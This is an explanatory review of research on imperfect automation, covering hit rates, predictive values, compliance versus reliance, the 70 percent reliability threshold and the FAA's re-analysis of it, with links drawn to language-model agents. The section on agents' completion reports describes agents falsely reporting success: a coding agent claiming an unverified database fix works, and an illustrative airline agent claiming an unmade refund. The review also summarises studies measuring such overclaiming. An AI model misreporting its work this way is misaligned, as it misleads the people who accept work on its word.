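# Reliability thresholds, compliance and reliance: what research on imperfect automation says about depending on language-model agents

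## What do reliability, compliance and reliance mean, and what is a language-model agent?

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, including automation. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, defines automation as a system or device that does all or part of a task people used to do. Automation is often useful but seldom perfect. A warning light may come on when nothing is wrong, or stay off while an engine ices up, and the person in charge is usually responsible either way. Researchers have therefore spent decades measuring how people behave when they work with a machine that is right most of the time, and what problems that behaviour causes them.

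The same difficulty now arises with language-model agents, which are programs that carry out a whole task, such as repairing a piece of software, and then report what they did. The older experiments mostly concern much simpler devices. Their best-known finding, that an aid tends to help its user only when it is right more than about 70 percent of the time, concerns alarms and detection aids.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

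An automated system can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. Diagnostic automation analyses information to indicate whether some condition is present, and leaves the decision to a person. Examples include smoke detectors and software that marks suspicious items in an X-ray of a suitcase.

Psychologists describe such devices with signal detection theory. The theory sorts every case by two facts, whether the condition (the "signal") was present and whether the device gave an alert. Schuler works through an example with 100 cases:

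| | Signal present | Signal absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 32 hits | 24 false alarms | 56 |
| **No alert** | 8 misses | 36 correct rejections | 44 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The signal is present in 40 of 100 cases, so its base rate is 0.40. The device alerts in 32 of those 40 cases, a hit rate of 0.80, and stays silent in 36 of the 60 cases without a signal, a correct-rejection rate of 0.60. These rates describe the device, but they are of limited use to its operator, who sees only whether it alerts and does not know whether the signal is present.

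That person needs the rows. Of the 56 alerts, 32 are right, which gives a positive predictive value of 0.57. Of the 44 silences, 36 are right, a negative predictive value of 0.82. Reliability, in the sense of the share of all cases in which the device is right, is (32 + 36)/100, or 0.68. (Schuler's printed sum has 24 where 36 belongs; the result of 0.68 is correct.)

Predictive values depend on how common the signal is, even if the device stays the same. Suppose the same device is used where the signal is present in only 10 of 100 cases. It still detects 80 percent of signals, now 8 of 10, and still stays silent in 60 percent of the other cases, now 54 of 90. It gives false alarms in the remaining 36, so only 8 of its 44 alerts are correct.

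| Measure | How to compute it | Base rate 0.40 | Base rate 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits / all signals | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correct-rejection rate | correct rejections / all cases without a signal | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Positive predictive value | hits / all alerts | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Negative predictive value | correct rejections / all silences | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Reliability | (hits + correct rejections) / all cases | 0.68 | 0.62 |

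Bayes' theorem gives the same result without counting. With hit rate *h*, correct-rejection rate *c* and base rate *b*, the positive predictive value is *hb* / (*hb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)). For the rarer signal that is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36), or 0.18. Real hazards are typically rare and, as Schuler notes, experimenters raise their frequency, so an alarm that was right more than half the time in the laboratory could be wrong four times out of five on the job.

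Reliability on its own can also mislead. If a signal is present in 10 cases out of 100, a device that never gives an alert is right 90 percent of the time but worthless. Two devices with the same reliability of 0.68 can make opposite errors. With 40 signals in 100 cases, one might catch every signal but raise 32 false alarms, while the other raises no false alarms but misses 32 signals. Designers can lower the threshold at which a device gives an alert so that it misses fewer signals, but it will then raise more false alarms. Its underlying ability to tell signal from noise (its sensitivity, written *d′*) stays the same.

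### Following the device, ignoring it, or looking for oneself

Compliance is acting on an alert, and reliance is refraining from action while the system is silent. A pilot complies with an icing warning by treating the engine for ice when the light comes on, and relies on it by flying on without treating the engine while the light is off. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer had students sort cases in a simulated production process with the help of a warning indicator, and suggested from the results that trust in a warning might have two dimensions. His later paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, developed this suggestion into the distinction between compliance and reliance.

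Compliance and reliance correspond to the rows of the table. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, say that, in principle, compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value and reliance only on the negative predictive value. In the first example above, someone who complied with every alert would act 56 times, 24 of them unnecessarily, and someone who relied on every silence would hold back 44 times, 8 of them wrongly. Whether people actually keep the two judgements separate has to be tested. In their experiment, a red cue meant "threat" and a green one meant "no threat", so reliance there meant treating an explicit all-clear as correct.

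Before accepting or rejecting the device's output, the person can often cross-check it by looking at the underlying evidence, such as a photograph, a video feed or the machine itself. Cross-checking can remove the uncertainty, but it takes time and attention away from the person's other tasks.

All of these terms name behaviour. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) consider this the terms' chief merit, since an observer can count how often someone acts on an alert but has to infer how much that person trusts the device. Trust and behaviour can differ, as with the operators Drnec and colleagues cite who reported high trust in an automated system and then chose to run the process by hand.

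In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used the term misuse for relying on automation so much that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions, and disuse for neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the possible benefit. Parasuraman and Riley thought that false alarms were a common cause of disuse, and that these often happened because designers balanced false alarms against misses without considering the base rate. The second column of figures above shows how this would look to a user, with an alarm that has a respectable hit rate but is nearly always wrong when it sounds.

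Judging whether someone trusts a system too much or too little requires a standard. Schuler mentions one from Dzindolet and colleagues, under which distrusting a system more accurate than oneself is disuse and trusting a less accurate one is misuse. The rule is clear, but applying it requires knowing both accuracies, and it leaves out the possibility of cross-checking.

The word "reliance" regularly causes confusion because it has a broad and a narrow sense. Parasuraman and Riley define misuse as "overreliance", and the subtitle of Lee and See's paper is "Designing for Appropriate Reliance". Both use the word broadly, to mean following automation in general, including its alerts. Writers on artificial intelligence have mostly kept this sense, so they say that someone who accepts a chatbot's answer "relies" on it. In Meyer's narrower sense, that person may not be relying on the chatbot, because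 it was not silent and the person did not refrain from anything. Schuler's term "dependence" covers both compliance and reliance, so it is the safer word for what papers on AI call reliance.

### Agents and their closing reports

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue the text it is given. On its own it can only produce text. An agent adds tools and a loop. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, passes the model the user's request and a description of the available tools, such as commands that open a file, run a program, query a database or click a button on a web page. The model outputs a request to use one of them. The harness carries out that request and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message or the harness reaches a limit on steps or time.

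Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a case from real conversations between software developers and agents. A developer's program was failing because its database was missing tables. The agent edited the code to create the tables at startup and, without establishing that this worked, reported that the change ensured they would exist. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent looked again at the routine meant to create the tables and found that it discarded every database command, because each began with a comment.

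The same request can end differently on two runs. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Usually the choice makes little difference. But if the model opens a different file first on one run, it has different material to work from at the next step, and the runs can diverge widely. Websites and servers may also have changed between runs.

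In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran each task twenty times per model. One task was to vet 240 mathematical proof files before sign-off. With the same instructions and files each time, xAI's Grok 4.6 handed part of the job to subagents (further agents that it starts and directs) on five attempts and did all the reading itself on the other fifteen. Because an agent can approach the same task differently each time, its reliability has to mean the share of attempts at a stated kind of task that succeed. A single successful run is weak evidence of reliability.

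When the agent stops, it normally writes a completion report, its own account of what it did and whether the task succeeded. Yang and colleagues explain that this report matters because developers increasingly hand over a task, do something else, and come back to read it, and it is often the only account they read before accepting the work. When a job runs over several sessions, the next agent may also have little other information about the earlier work.

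An agent's report that it has completed a task can be false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that tells a passenger it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the passenger's card, when the airline's database has no record of either. Advani offers this as an illustration and does not tie it to a particular logged conversation. Advani uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it did not. After a crash or a refusal, the passenger would at least have known to try again.

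An agent's reliability is separate from the accuracy of its reports. If an agent fails at half its attempts but admits every failure, its reliability is 0.50 and its user can always believe its reports. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can also do the work successfully and describe it inaccurately. A person deciding whether to accept an agent's work therefore needs to know both how often the agent succeeds and how often its claims of success are true.

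A completion report looks much like the output of diagnostic automation. The condition is "the task is done", and the agent indicates whether it is present or absent. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), a study of agents that operate web pages, comes close to making this connection when it says that a system that treats an agent's completion signal as evidence of success should know how often that signal is wrong. In the table's terms, this is a question of predictive value. The base rate is the agent's success rate at the task, so a report of success is less credible on a task the agent usually fails, unless the agent is also much better at noticing failure there.

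An alarm gives one of two signals about something outside itself, whereas an agent does the work and then describes it in free text. Its report may combine a true statement about passing tests with a false one about what they prove. When an agent reports "done", the message is closer to the green cue in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues than to a silent siren, and it is not obvious where in the table a confident fabrication (an invented statement or result that the agent presents as fact) should go. Cross-checking can also take more effort. Looking at a photograph takes seconds, while checking a software repair may mean reading the code and running it, which is part of the work the user hoped to hand over. In the typical alarm experiment, a participant dealt with one device that gave one of two signals at an error rate the experimenter had chosen. It is an open question how far those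 findings hold for someone reading an agent's report, where none of these things is fixed.

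## Where does the 70 percent figure come from, and how firm is it?

The 70 percent figure comes from Wickens and Dixon (2007), *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*. They pooled published experiments comparing people working with and without an imperfect aid, and estimated that an aid has to be 70 percent reliable before it improves performance. Five years later, researchers working for the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) repeated the analysis with a different statistical method. Their estimate was 65 percent, but it was so uncertain that they doubted it could serve as a standard.

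### How Wickens and Dixon arrived at 0.70

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment of the general type that the synthesis drew on. Four groups of participants flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft through a series of legs while carrying out a mission, watching the ground and monitoring the aircraft's systems. One group had no automated aid for the monitoring, and another had an aid that was always right. The other two groups had aids that were right 60 percent of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The performance of either 60 percent group can be compared with that of the group with no aid.

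Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, the FAA re-analysis, list four conditions that Wickens and Dixon required of a study:

1. The user could see all the raw data. The aid had no information that the user lacked, and having the aid did not restrict what the user could look at.
2. The experiment had a baseline condition, in which people worked from the raw data alone, and at least one condition with an aid that was sometimes wrong.
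3. The study described the aid's output in enough detail for a reader to calculate its reliability.
4. Users knew that the aid erred, either because they had met its errors in training or because the experimenters had told them.

These conditions limit the 0.70 figure to aids that duplicate what users could find out alone, and to users who expect mistakes. The first condition excludes a smoke detector in an empty kitchen, because a person asleep upstairs has no raw data to fall back on. For that person, even a poor detector may be much better than none. The fourth excludes people who believe their aid is perfect and then see it fail for the first time.

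The synthesis is usually said to cover 20 studies and 35 comparisons. Rein and colleagues also count 35 comparisons but only 16 studies, although the nine studies they kept and the eight they name as dropped add up to 17. Many of the comparisons are related to one another, because a single study often tested several levels of reliability or measured both errors and response times. Most of the comparisons concerned the task that the aid was meant to help with, and some concerned another task that the participant was doing at the same time.

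Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not statistically significant. A few comparisons, from studies that tested several levels of reliability, scored 2 or −2. For example, if people did significantly worse with an 80 percent reliable aid than with no aid, and significantly worse still with a 60 percent reliable aid, the 80 percent condition would score −1 and the 60 percent condition −2.

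A straight line fitted to predict the score from the aid's reliability explained about 41 percent of the variance in the scores. It crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Below that point, an aid was more likely to worsen performance than to improve it.

### The FAA's re-analysis

The FAA wanted such a number because it was considering whether to show radar controllers the predictions of a tool called Conflict Probe, which predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close to each other. At the time, the predictions appeared only on the display of the controller who handles flight data. Controllers generally thought that the tool gave too many false alerts, so it might distract the person watching the radar.

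Rein and colleagues kept the four conditions but were stricter about the baseline. They dropped some studies for lacking a comparable unaided condition, and others for comparing the baseline only with an average over several levels of reliability. After adding three studies that Wickens and Dixon had not used, they had 34 comparisons from 12 studies.

They also replaced the scores with an effect size, Cohen's *d*. This is the mean performance with the aid minus the mean without it, divided by the standard deviation of performance. A positive *d* means people did better with the aid. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

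The change matters because statistical significance depends heavily on how many people took part. In an experiment on detecting conflicts between aircraft, an aid that was right 83 percent of the time improved one measure of performance by 1.06 standard deviations, but the difference was not significant. In an artificial detection task, an improvement of 0.43 standard deviations was significant. Under Wickens and Dixon's rule, the larger effect scores 0 and the smaller one scores 1.

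The line fitted to the effect sizes was *d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64, which reaches zero at a reliability of 0.65 (4.64 / 7.11). It predicts a modest loss (*d* = −0.37) at a reliability of 0.60 and a large gain (*d* = 1.05) at 0.80. But it explained only 24 percent of the variance. The individual results show why, and the table lists 21 of the 34 comparisons.

| Task | Participants | Aid's reliability | Effect of the aid (*d*) | Other tasks at the same time? |
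|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying an aircraft | Students | 0.60 | −2.37, −2.23, −1.01, 0.37 | Yes |
| Operating an uncrewed aircraft | Pilots and students | 0.64 | −0.78, −0.68, −0.43, −0.42 | Yes |
| Operating an uncrewed aircraft | Pilots and students | 0.80 | −0.33, −0.02 | Yes |
| Air traffic control | Certified controllers | 0.67 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Air traffic control | Certified controllers | 0.75 | 0.49 | Yes |
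| Artificial visual search | Unknown | 0.67 | 2.89, 3.23 | No |
| Artificial visual search | Students | 0.75 | 1.02, 1.84 | No |
| Artificial visual search | Students | 0.95 | 5.78, 6.46 | No |
| Baggage screening | Volunteers | 0.78 | 0.61, 1.23, 2.46 | No |

Students flying an aircraft did much worse with an aid that was right 60 percent of the time, while people searching an artificial display did far better with one that was right 67 percent of the time. All nine negative effects in the set of 34 come from the two experiments at the top of the table, which the same research group ran with very similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that nobody could estimate a crossover without these two studies, because the aid never made performance worse in the other ten. Wickens and Dixon's larger set had only slightly more evidence of harm. Five of its studies had found that automation made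 performance significantly worse, but Rein and colleagues had to drop three of those because they didn't compare performance directly with the baseline.

The last column of the table suggests another explanation for the losses. In 19 of the 34 comparisons, participants had no other task, and in every one they did better with the aid. The losses all occurred when people were flying or operating an aircraft while handling other tasks. With one exception, the studies that tested aids with reliability below 0.70 also gave participants several tasks, so a line fitted to reliability alone cannot separate the harm of an unreliable aid from the difficulty of attending to it while busy.

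The estimate is also sensitive to individual results. The two very large effects from the search task with students influenced the line most. When Rein and colleagues removed them, the crossover moved only to 0.62, but the variance explained fell to 13 percent. They then drew a million random samples of 34 comparisons from their set, allowing repeats, and fitted a line to each. The middle 95 percent of the resulting crossover points ran from 0.39 to 0.72. The lower end is hardly plausible as a threshold, because an aid that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 39 percent of the time does worse than chance. It reflects how little evidence there is about unreliable aids. Even this interval may be too narrow, since the procedure treats all 34 comparisons as independent although several come from the same experiment.

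Rein and colleagues also tested other measures of the aid's accuracy. They found no dependable relation between the aid's benefit and either its hit rate or its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right (the correlation was 0.18 for each). The false-alarm rate had a borderline negative correlation with benefit (−0.41), as expected if false alarms do harm. But this result depended on four extreme comparisons, and without them the correlation was +0.42. With so few and such varied experiments, this is weak evidence that these measures are unimportant. Still, the FAA could not draw from this literature a minimum positive predictive value, the measure that Rein and colleagues thought controllers would find easiest to understand.

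Later papers have not always repeated the caution. The conference paper *Meta-analysis of the Effect of Imperfect Alert Automation on System Performance*, by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2013), followed *Separation Management*. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, cites the 2013 paper as showing that 67 percent reliability is associated with performance gains, but gives no interval.

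### How the same tool can pass and fail

To compare Conflict Probe with the crossover, the FAA then needed a figure for the tool's reliability. FAA engineers had tested it on recorded air traffic around Washington. Controllers normally prevent conflicts before they happen, so the engineers shifted the flights in time to create some. They defined a conflict as two aircraft being less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically at the same time. To include cases without conflicts, they used every pair that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet of each other. This gave about 17,000 encounters, almost all of them harmless.

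The published rates imply roughly the following counts for the best version of the tool:

| | Conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 146 | 590 |
| **No alert, or an alert that came too late** | 14 | 16,250 |

Rein and colleagues calculated reliability in two ways. The generous version is the usual formula. The strict version leaves out correct rejections and divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms.

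- Generous: (146 + 16,250) / 17,000, or 0.96.
- Strict: 146 / (146 + 14 + 590), or 0.19.

Conflict Probe is far above the crossover on the first calculation but below even the lower end of the FAA's wide interval on the second. The two calculations also conflicted for traffic around Chicago, giving 0.95 and 0.24. The engineers had also tried a graded classification, which counted a pair of aircraft that passed just outside 5 miles as partly a conflict, but the two results for Washington were still 0.97 and 0.33.

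The generous figure is high because conflicts were rare. A tool that never gave an alert, like the silent device in the earlier example, would have a reliability of 0.99 by this measure, higher than Conflict Probe's. The strict figure errs the other way by giving no credit for correct silence, even when that silence is useful. Staying silent about two aircraft that will pass 6 miles apart may save the controller some work, though staying silent about a pair that never comes closer than 24 miles tells the controller nothing useful. Rein and colleagues conclude that a correct response should raise the tool's measured accuracy only to the extent that it informs the controller, and that controllers would have to say which encounters matter.

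Whether the tool is more reliable than the crossover depends on how many of the 16,250 correct rejections controllers cared about. Its reliability would be 0.84 if they cared about 3,000 of them, but 0.65, the crossover value, if they cared about only 1,000.

The experiments behind the crossover have the same problem. Some reported no correct rejections, while in others correct rejections made up as much as 95 percent of all events. In one artificial detection task, an aid had a reliability of 0.95 even though it missed 60 percent of the signals and 60 percent of its alerts were false. An average of such studies mixes the generous and strict formulas, so no single way of calculating a tool's reliability would make it properly comparable with 0.65 or 0.70.

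The frequent signals in laboratory experiments make the comparison harder still. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, also from 2007, student pilots steered with one hand while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course, with an alert to help them. In one condition, 46 of the 80 aircraft were on such a course. The alert caught 36 of these and raised 10 false alarms, so its reliability was 0.75 and 78 percent of its alerts were right.

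If the same alert, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, monitored traffic like that around Washington, where about 1 encounter in 100 was a conflict, its reliability would drop only to 0.71. That is still above Wickens and Dixon's 0.70 threshold, but only about 3 in every 100 alerts would be correct.

### What the crossover depends on

The crossover is the reliability at which a person does equally well with and without the aid, so it depends on how accurate that person is alone. Someone who always followed the aid would be as accurate as the aid, so their break-even point would be their own unaided accuracy. For such users, an aid that is right 75 percent of the time would help a novice who is right 60 percent of the time and harm an expert who is right 95 percent of the time. Real users fall between always following the aid and ignoring it. Wickens and Colcombe summarise the research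 as showing that people with an aid more accurate than they are do better than they would alone, but not as well as if they had always followed it.

Rein and colleagues argue against applying the 0.65 figure to air traffic control mainly because most participants in the experiments were not experts at the task. Non-experts start from a lower level of performance, so an aid has more room to help them. Experienced controllers already perform very well, so even an aid with a reliability of 0.80 or 0.90 might harm their work. Only one of the 12 studies concerned air traffic control. The controllers in it gained almost nothing from an aid with a reliability of 0.67 and a moderate amount from one with 0.75. These results are consistent with the concern, but two comparisons are too few to confirm it.

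Users could in principle ignore any aid, so when people do worse with one than without it, the cause must be how they use it or the demands it places on them. Schuler notes that monitoring an imperfect aid is one such demand on attention, and separates studies with a single task from those in which the person has a second one, such as keeping a cursor on target or searching for words. The added demand would explain why people in the FAA's data did worse with an aid only in experiments with several tasks.

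People can also do worse by following an aid's bad advice. Wickens and Colcombe observe that people depend less on an aid as its reliability falls, but may keep depending on it below the threshold, even when they would do better to ignore it. They put that threshold at about 0.75, but one of the two works they cite in support is Wickens and Dixon's synthesis, which was published the same year and gives 0.70. These researchers evidently treated the figure as approximate.

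Training could also move the crossover. Rein and colleagues expect a poor aid to do less harm and a good one to help more when users know how reliable it is and in which conditions it tends to fail. Participants in the experiments knew their aid made mistakes but had less training and experience with it than controllers would have on the job.

For these reasons, the crossover cannot depend on the aid alone. It is also a poor safety standard, because it is based on average performance and does not account for how serious each error is. An aid could raise average performance and still lead a controller to miss a conflict that ends in a collision. The crossover also does not show when people start checking an aid's output for themselves. It is uncertain whether language-model agents have a comparable crossover, since a person without an agent has to do the whole task, not just judge whether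 a signal is present.

### Later tests

Signal detection theory gives a useful standard for later experiments, because it predicts how well a person could do by making the best possible use of an aid. If the person's errors and the aid's errors are independent, the best sensitivity they can reach together is

*d′*(together) = √(*d′*(person)² + *d′*(aid)²).

When signals are present half the time and neither party leans towards "yes" or "no", a reliability of 0.75 corresponds to a *d′* of 1.35. For a person who is right 75 percent of the time alone, the formula gives these limits:

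| Aid's reliability | Aid's *d′* | Best possible accuracy together | Gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 0.85 | 2.07 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 0.96 | 3.50 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

These are upper limits because they assume that the aid reports how strong its evidence is, not just a yes or no. Even at these limits, an aid with a reliability of 0.60 would barely help this person, and it can do harm if the person follows it too often or spends time on it.

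Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids at these three levels. Participants made yes-or-no judgements either alone or with an aid. Those with the 85 percent and 96 percent aids discriminated better than people working alone, but those with the 60 percent aid did not. Participants with the 60 percent aid still came close to the best possible use of it, because the best use of a poor aid is to give it little weight. Those with the better aids also gave the advice little weight, and so lost much of the possible benefit.

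*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes a similar shortfall with a strong aid, which had a *d′* of 3 (a reliability of about 0.93 under the same assumptions) and reported its certainty in each judgement. Participants with this aid performed close to the least efficient of the comparison models. They also combined their judgements with the aid's less efficiently than pairs of people combined judgements with each other. An aid's reliability therefore limits how much it can help, and users often get far less help than that limit allows. Two groups with the same aid could therefore show different crossover points.

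Bartlett and McCarley's result is broadly consistent with the older figure, since the aids that helped were well above 70 percent reliable and the one that did not was below it. But their 60 percent aid only failed to improve performance, whereas the students flying an aircraft suffered large losses at the same reliability. Workload may explain the difference, since losses in the FAA's data appeared only when participants had several tasks. The experiment cannot show whether 65 or 70 percent is the more accurate figure, because it tested nothing between 60 and 85 percent.

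## Do false alarms and misses damage different kinds of dependence?

Meyer (2001, 2004) argued that false alarms should reduce compliance with alerts, and that misses should reduce reliance on silence. Experiments mostly support both predictions, but their results differ on whether false alarms also reduce reliance, which they should not do if Meyer is right.

### The decision after an alert and the decision after silence

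The argument starts from what a sensible person would do with a device whose output they cannot check. Suppose acting when nothing is wrong does harm *F*, and failing to act on a real problem does harm *M*. If the probability of a problem is *p*, the average harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from acting and *pM* from doing nothing, so acting is better whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). After an alert, *p* is the positive predictive value, and after silence it is 1 minus the negative predictive value.

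If a missed problem is nine times as bad as an unnecessary action, the threshold is 0.10. The person should comply with alerts if more than 10 percent of them are right (the positive predictive value), and rely on silence if it is right more than 90 percent of the time (the negative predictive value). Neither value affects the other decision.

This independence holds for predictive values but not for error counts. The device in the first section's example stayed silent in 36 harmless cases and missed 8 signals. If it raised 40 false alarms instead of 24, it would stay silent in only 20 harmless cases. Its negative predictive value would fall from 0.82 to 0.71, which would be a good reason to rely less on its silence. A fair test therefore has to change one predictive value while holding the other constant.

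False alarms and misses should also hurt performance on different tasks. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes both mechanisms. People who have experienced many false alarms respond to alerts late or not at all, so they do worse at the task the alarm is meant to help with. People who know that the device misses problems keep checking the underlying evidence themselves, which takes attention from their other work.

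However, people may not judge a device's alarms and its silence separately. Someone who has heard many false alarms might decide that the device is bad and stop trusting its silence too.

### The "cry wolf" effect

The "cry wolf" effect is people's tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or ignore them, after many false ones. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reviews two early studies. Getty and colleagues found in 1995 that people responded quickly to alarms that were right at least 39 percent of the time, but slowly when only 25 percent were right. Also in 1995, Bliss and colleagues reported that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were right, a pattern called probability matching.

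Probability matching is a poor strategy when nobody can check the alarms. If 75 percent of alarms are right, someone who responds to all of them decides correctly 75 percent of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75 percent of them decides correctly only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments with 256 participants in total. Participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered chemicals by doing mental arithmetic while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light meant that a container was faulty and a green light meant that it was not. The system always caught 80 percent of faulty containers and gave false alarms for 40 percent of good ones. Only the share of faulty containers differed between the five groups, and the published rates imply the following figures:

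| Share of containers that were faulty | Reliability | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. They responded to only about 16 percent of alarms in the group where 10 percent were right, and to nearly all alarms in the groups where 70 or 90 percent were right. Reliability differed by only 15 points between the extreme groups, so it would have predicted this difference in behaviour poorly.

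Participants varied widely around the averages. Of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and 3 responded to practically all. Ignoring the alarms was reasonable under the experiment's rules, which penalised both kinds of wrong decision equally, and it left more time for the arithmetic. In a real plant, where a missed fault may do far more harm than a needless intervention, ignoring them could be dangerous.

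In the second experiment, participants could look at a heat image of the container before deciding, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90 percent of alarms were false, participants checked most of them and nobody ignored nearly all of them. But performance on the other task suffered. Participants in the three groups with the least accurate alarms completed about 61 orders on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

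Making each check take about 14 seconds had little effect. With a third task to do, however, participants whose alarms were right 10 percent of the time ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90 percent. So a high rate of false alarms makes people ignore an alarm only when they are also too busy to check it or have no means of checking.

### The drone simulations

In the uncrewed-aircraft experiment described earlier, Wickens and colleagues recorded where student pilots looked as they searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for ten system failures. One imperfect aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other missed three failures and gave one false alarm. When the pilots had little else to do, all four groups detected every failure. The groups differed in their responses to failures that happened while they were inspecting a target, and in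 where they looked during quiet periods.

| | No aid | Aid always right | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond while busy (seconds) | 11.5 | 4.8 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| Looking time spent on gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Looking time spent on the ground view in quiet periods | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |

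Much of this fits Meyer's argument. When the aid that mostly missed failures gave an alert, pilots looked at the gauges after 4.0 seconds, as quickly as pilots with the perfect aid (4.5 seconds). Pilots whose aid gave many false alarms took 16 seconds to look, and then about 7 seconds longer than the perfect-aid group to respond. Misses affected pilots while the aid was silent. Pilots with the miss-prone aid watched the gauges more than pilots with no aid, although this did not help them detect more failures. They also tended to find fewer targets on the ground, though the evidence for that difference was weak.

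One result did not fit. Pilots whose aid gave many false alarms looked at the gauges during quiet periods twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid, and about as much as pilots with no aid. Wickens and colleagues suspected that the false alarms had made pilots distrust the aid in general. But this aid also missed a failure, so its users had some reason to keep watching.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes similar hints in related simulations. Dixon and Wickens (2006) found that misses affected only reliance while false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, but the measures were too insensitive to settle this. In another simulation, an unreliable aid helped pilots with the harder job of finding targets, and its false alarms disrupted their other work at least as much as its misses did.

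### The experiment with only one kind of error

Dixon and colleagues designed their own experiment to settle this. Published in 2007, it became the standard source for the claim that false alarms are worse than misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on a target while watching a gauge, and had to press a key if the needle left its permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, because the students had to work out that range from two numbers that changed on every trial.

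After some practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range on half of them. One group had no aid. The other three had an aid that spoke a warning when it detected a failure. The aid was always right for one of these groups and right 60 percent of the time for the other two. Its errors were all false alarms for one of those two groups and all misses for the other, and the experimenters told participants which kind to expect.

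| | No aid | Aid always right | Only false alarms | Only misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits / false alarms / misses / correct rejections | n/a | 40 / 0 / 0 / 40 | 40 / 32 / 0 / 8 | 8 / 0 / 32 / 40 |
| Positive predictive value | n/a | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Negative predictive value | n/a | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Users' sensitivity (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to respond to a failure (seconds) | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |

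On the gauge task, the group with false alarms did clearly worse than both the group with misses and people with no aid. The group with misses did not differ significantly from people with no aid.

How often users agreed with the aid helps explain this. They wrongly accepted 35 percent of its false alarms but only 5 percent of its misses. Together with the other agreement rates, this implies that the group with misses reported about 96 percent of failures although their aid announced only 20 percent, so they were evidently watching the gauge themselves. Misses did not reduce their compliance, since they responded to the alerts their aid did give in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as people with the perfect aid.

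To test reliance, Dixon and colleagues measured how well participants kept the cursor on target early in each trial, before any failure or alert. The aid that made only false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely ignore the gauge while it was silent. Their tracking still suffered, with a mean error of 243, compared with 182 in the group whose aid missed failures. Both groups did worse than people with the perfect aid. The technical report lists errors of 98 for no aid and 131 for the perfect aid, even though it reports that the perfect aid tended to improve tracking. Since a lower error is better, these two numbers are probably swapped.

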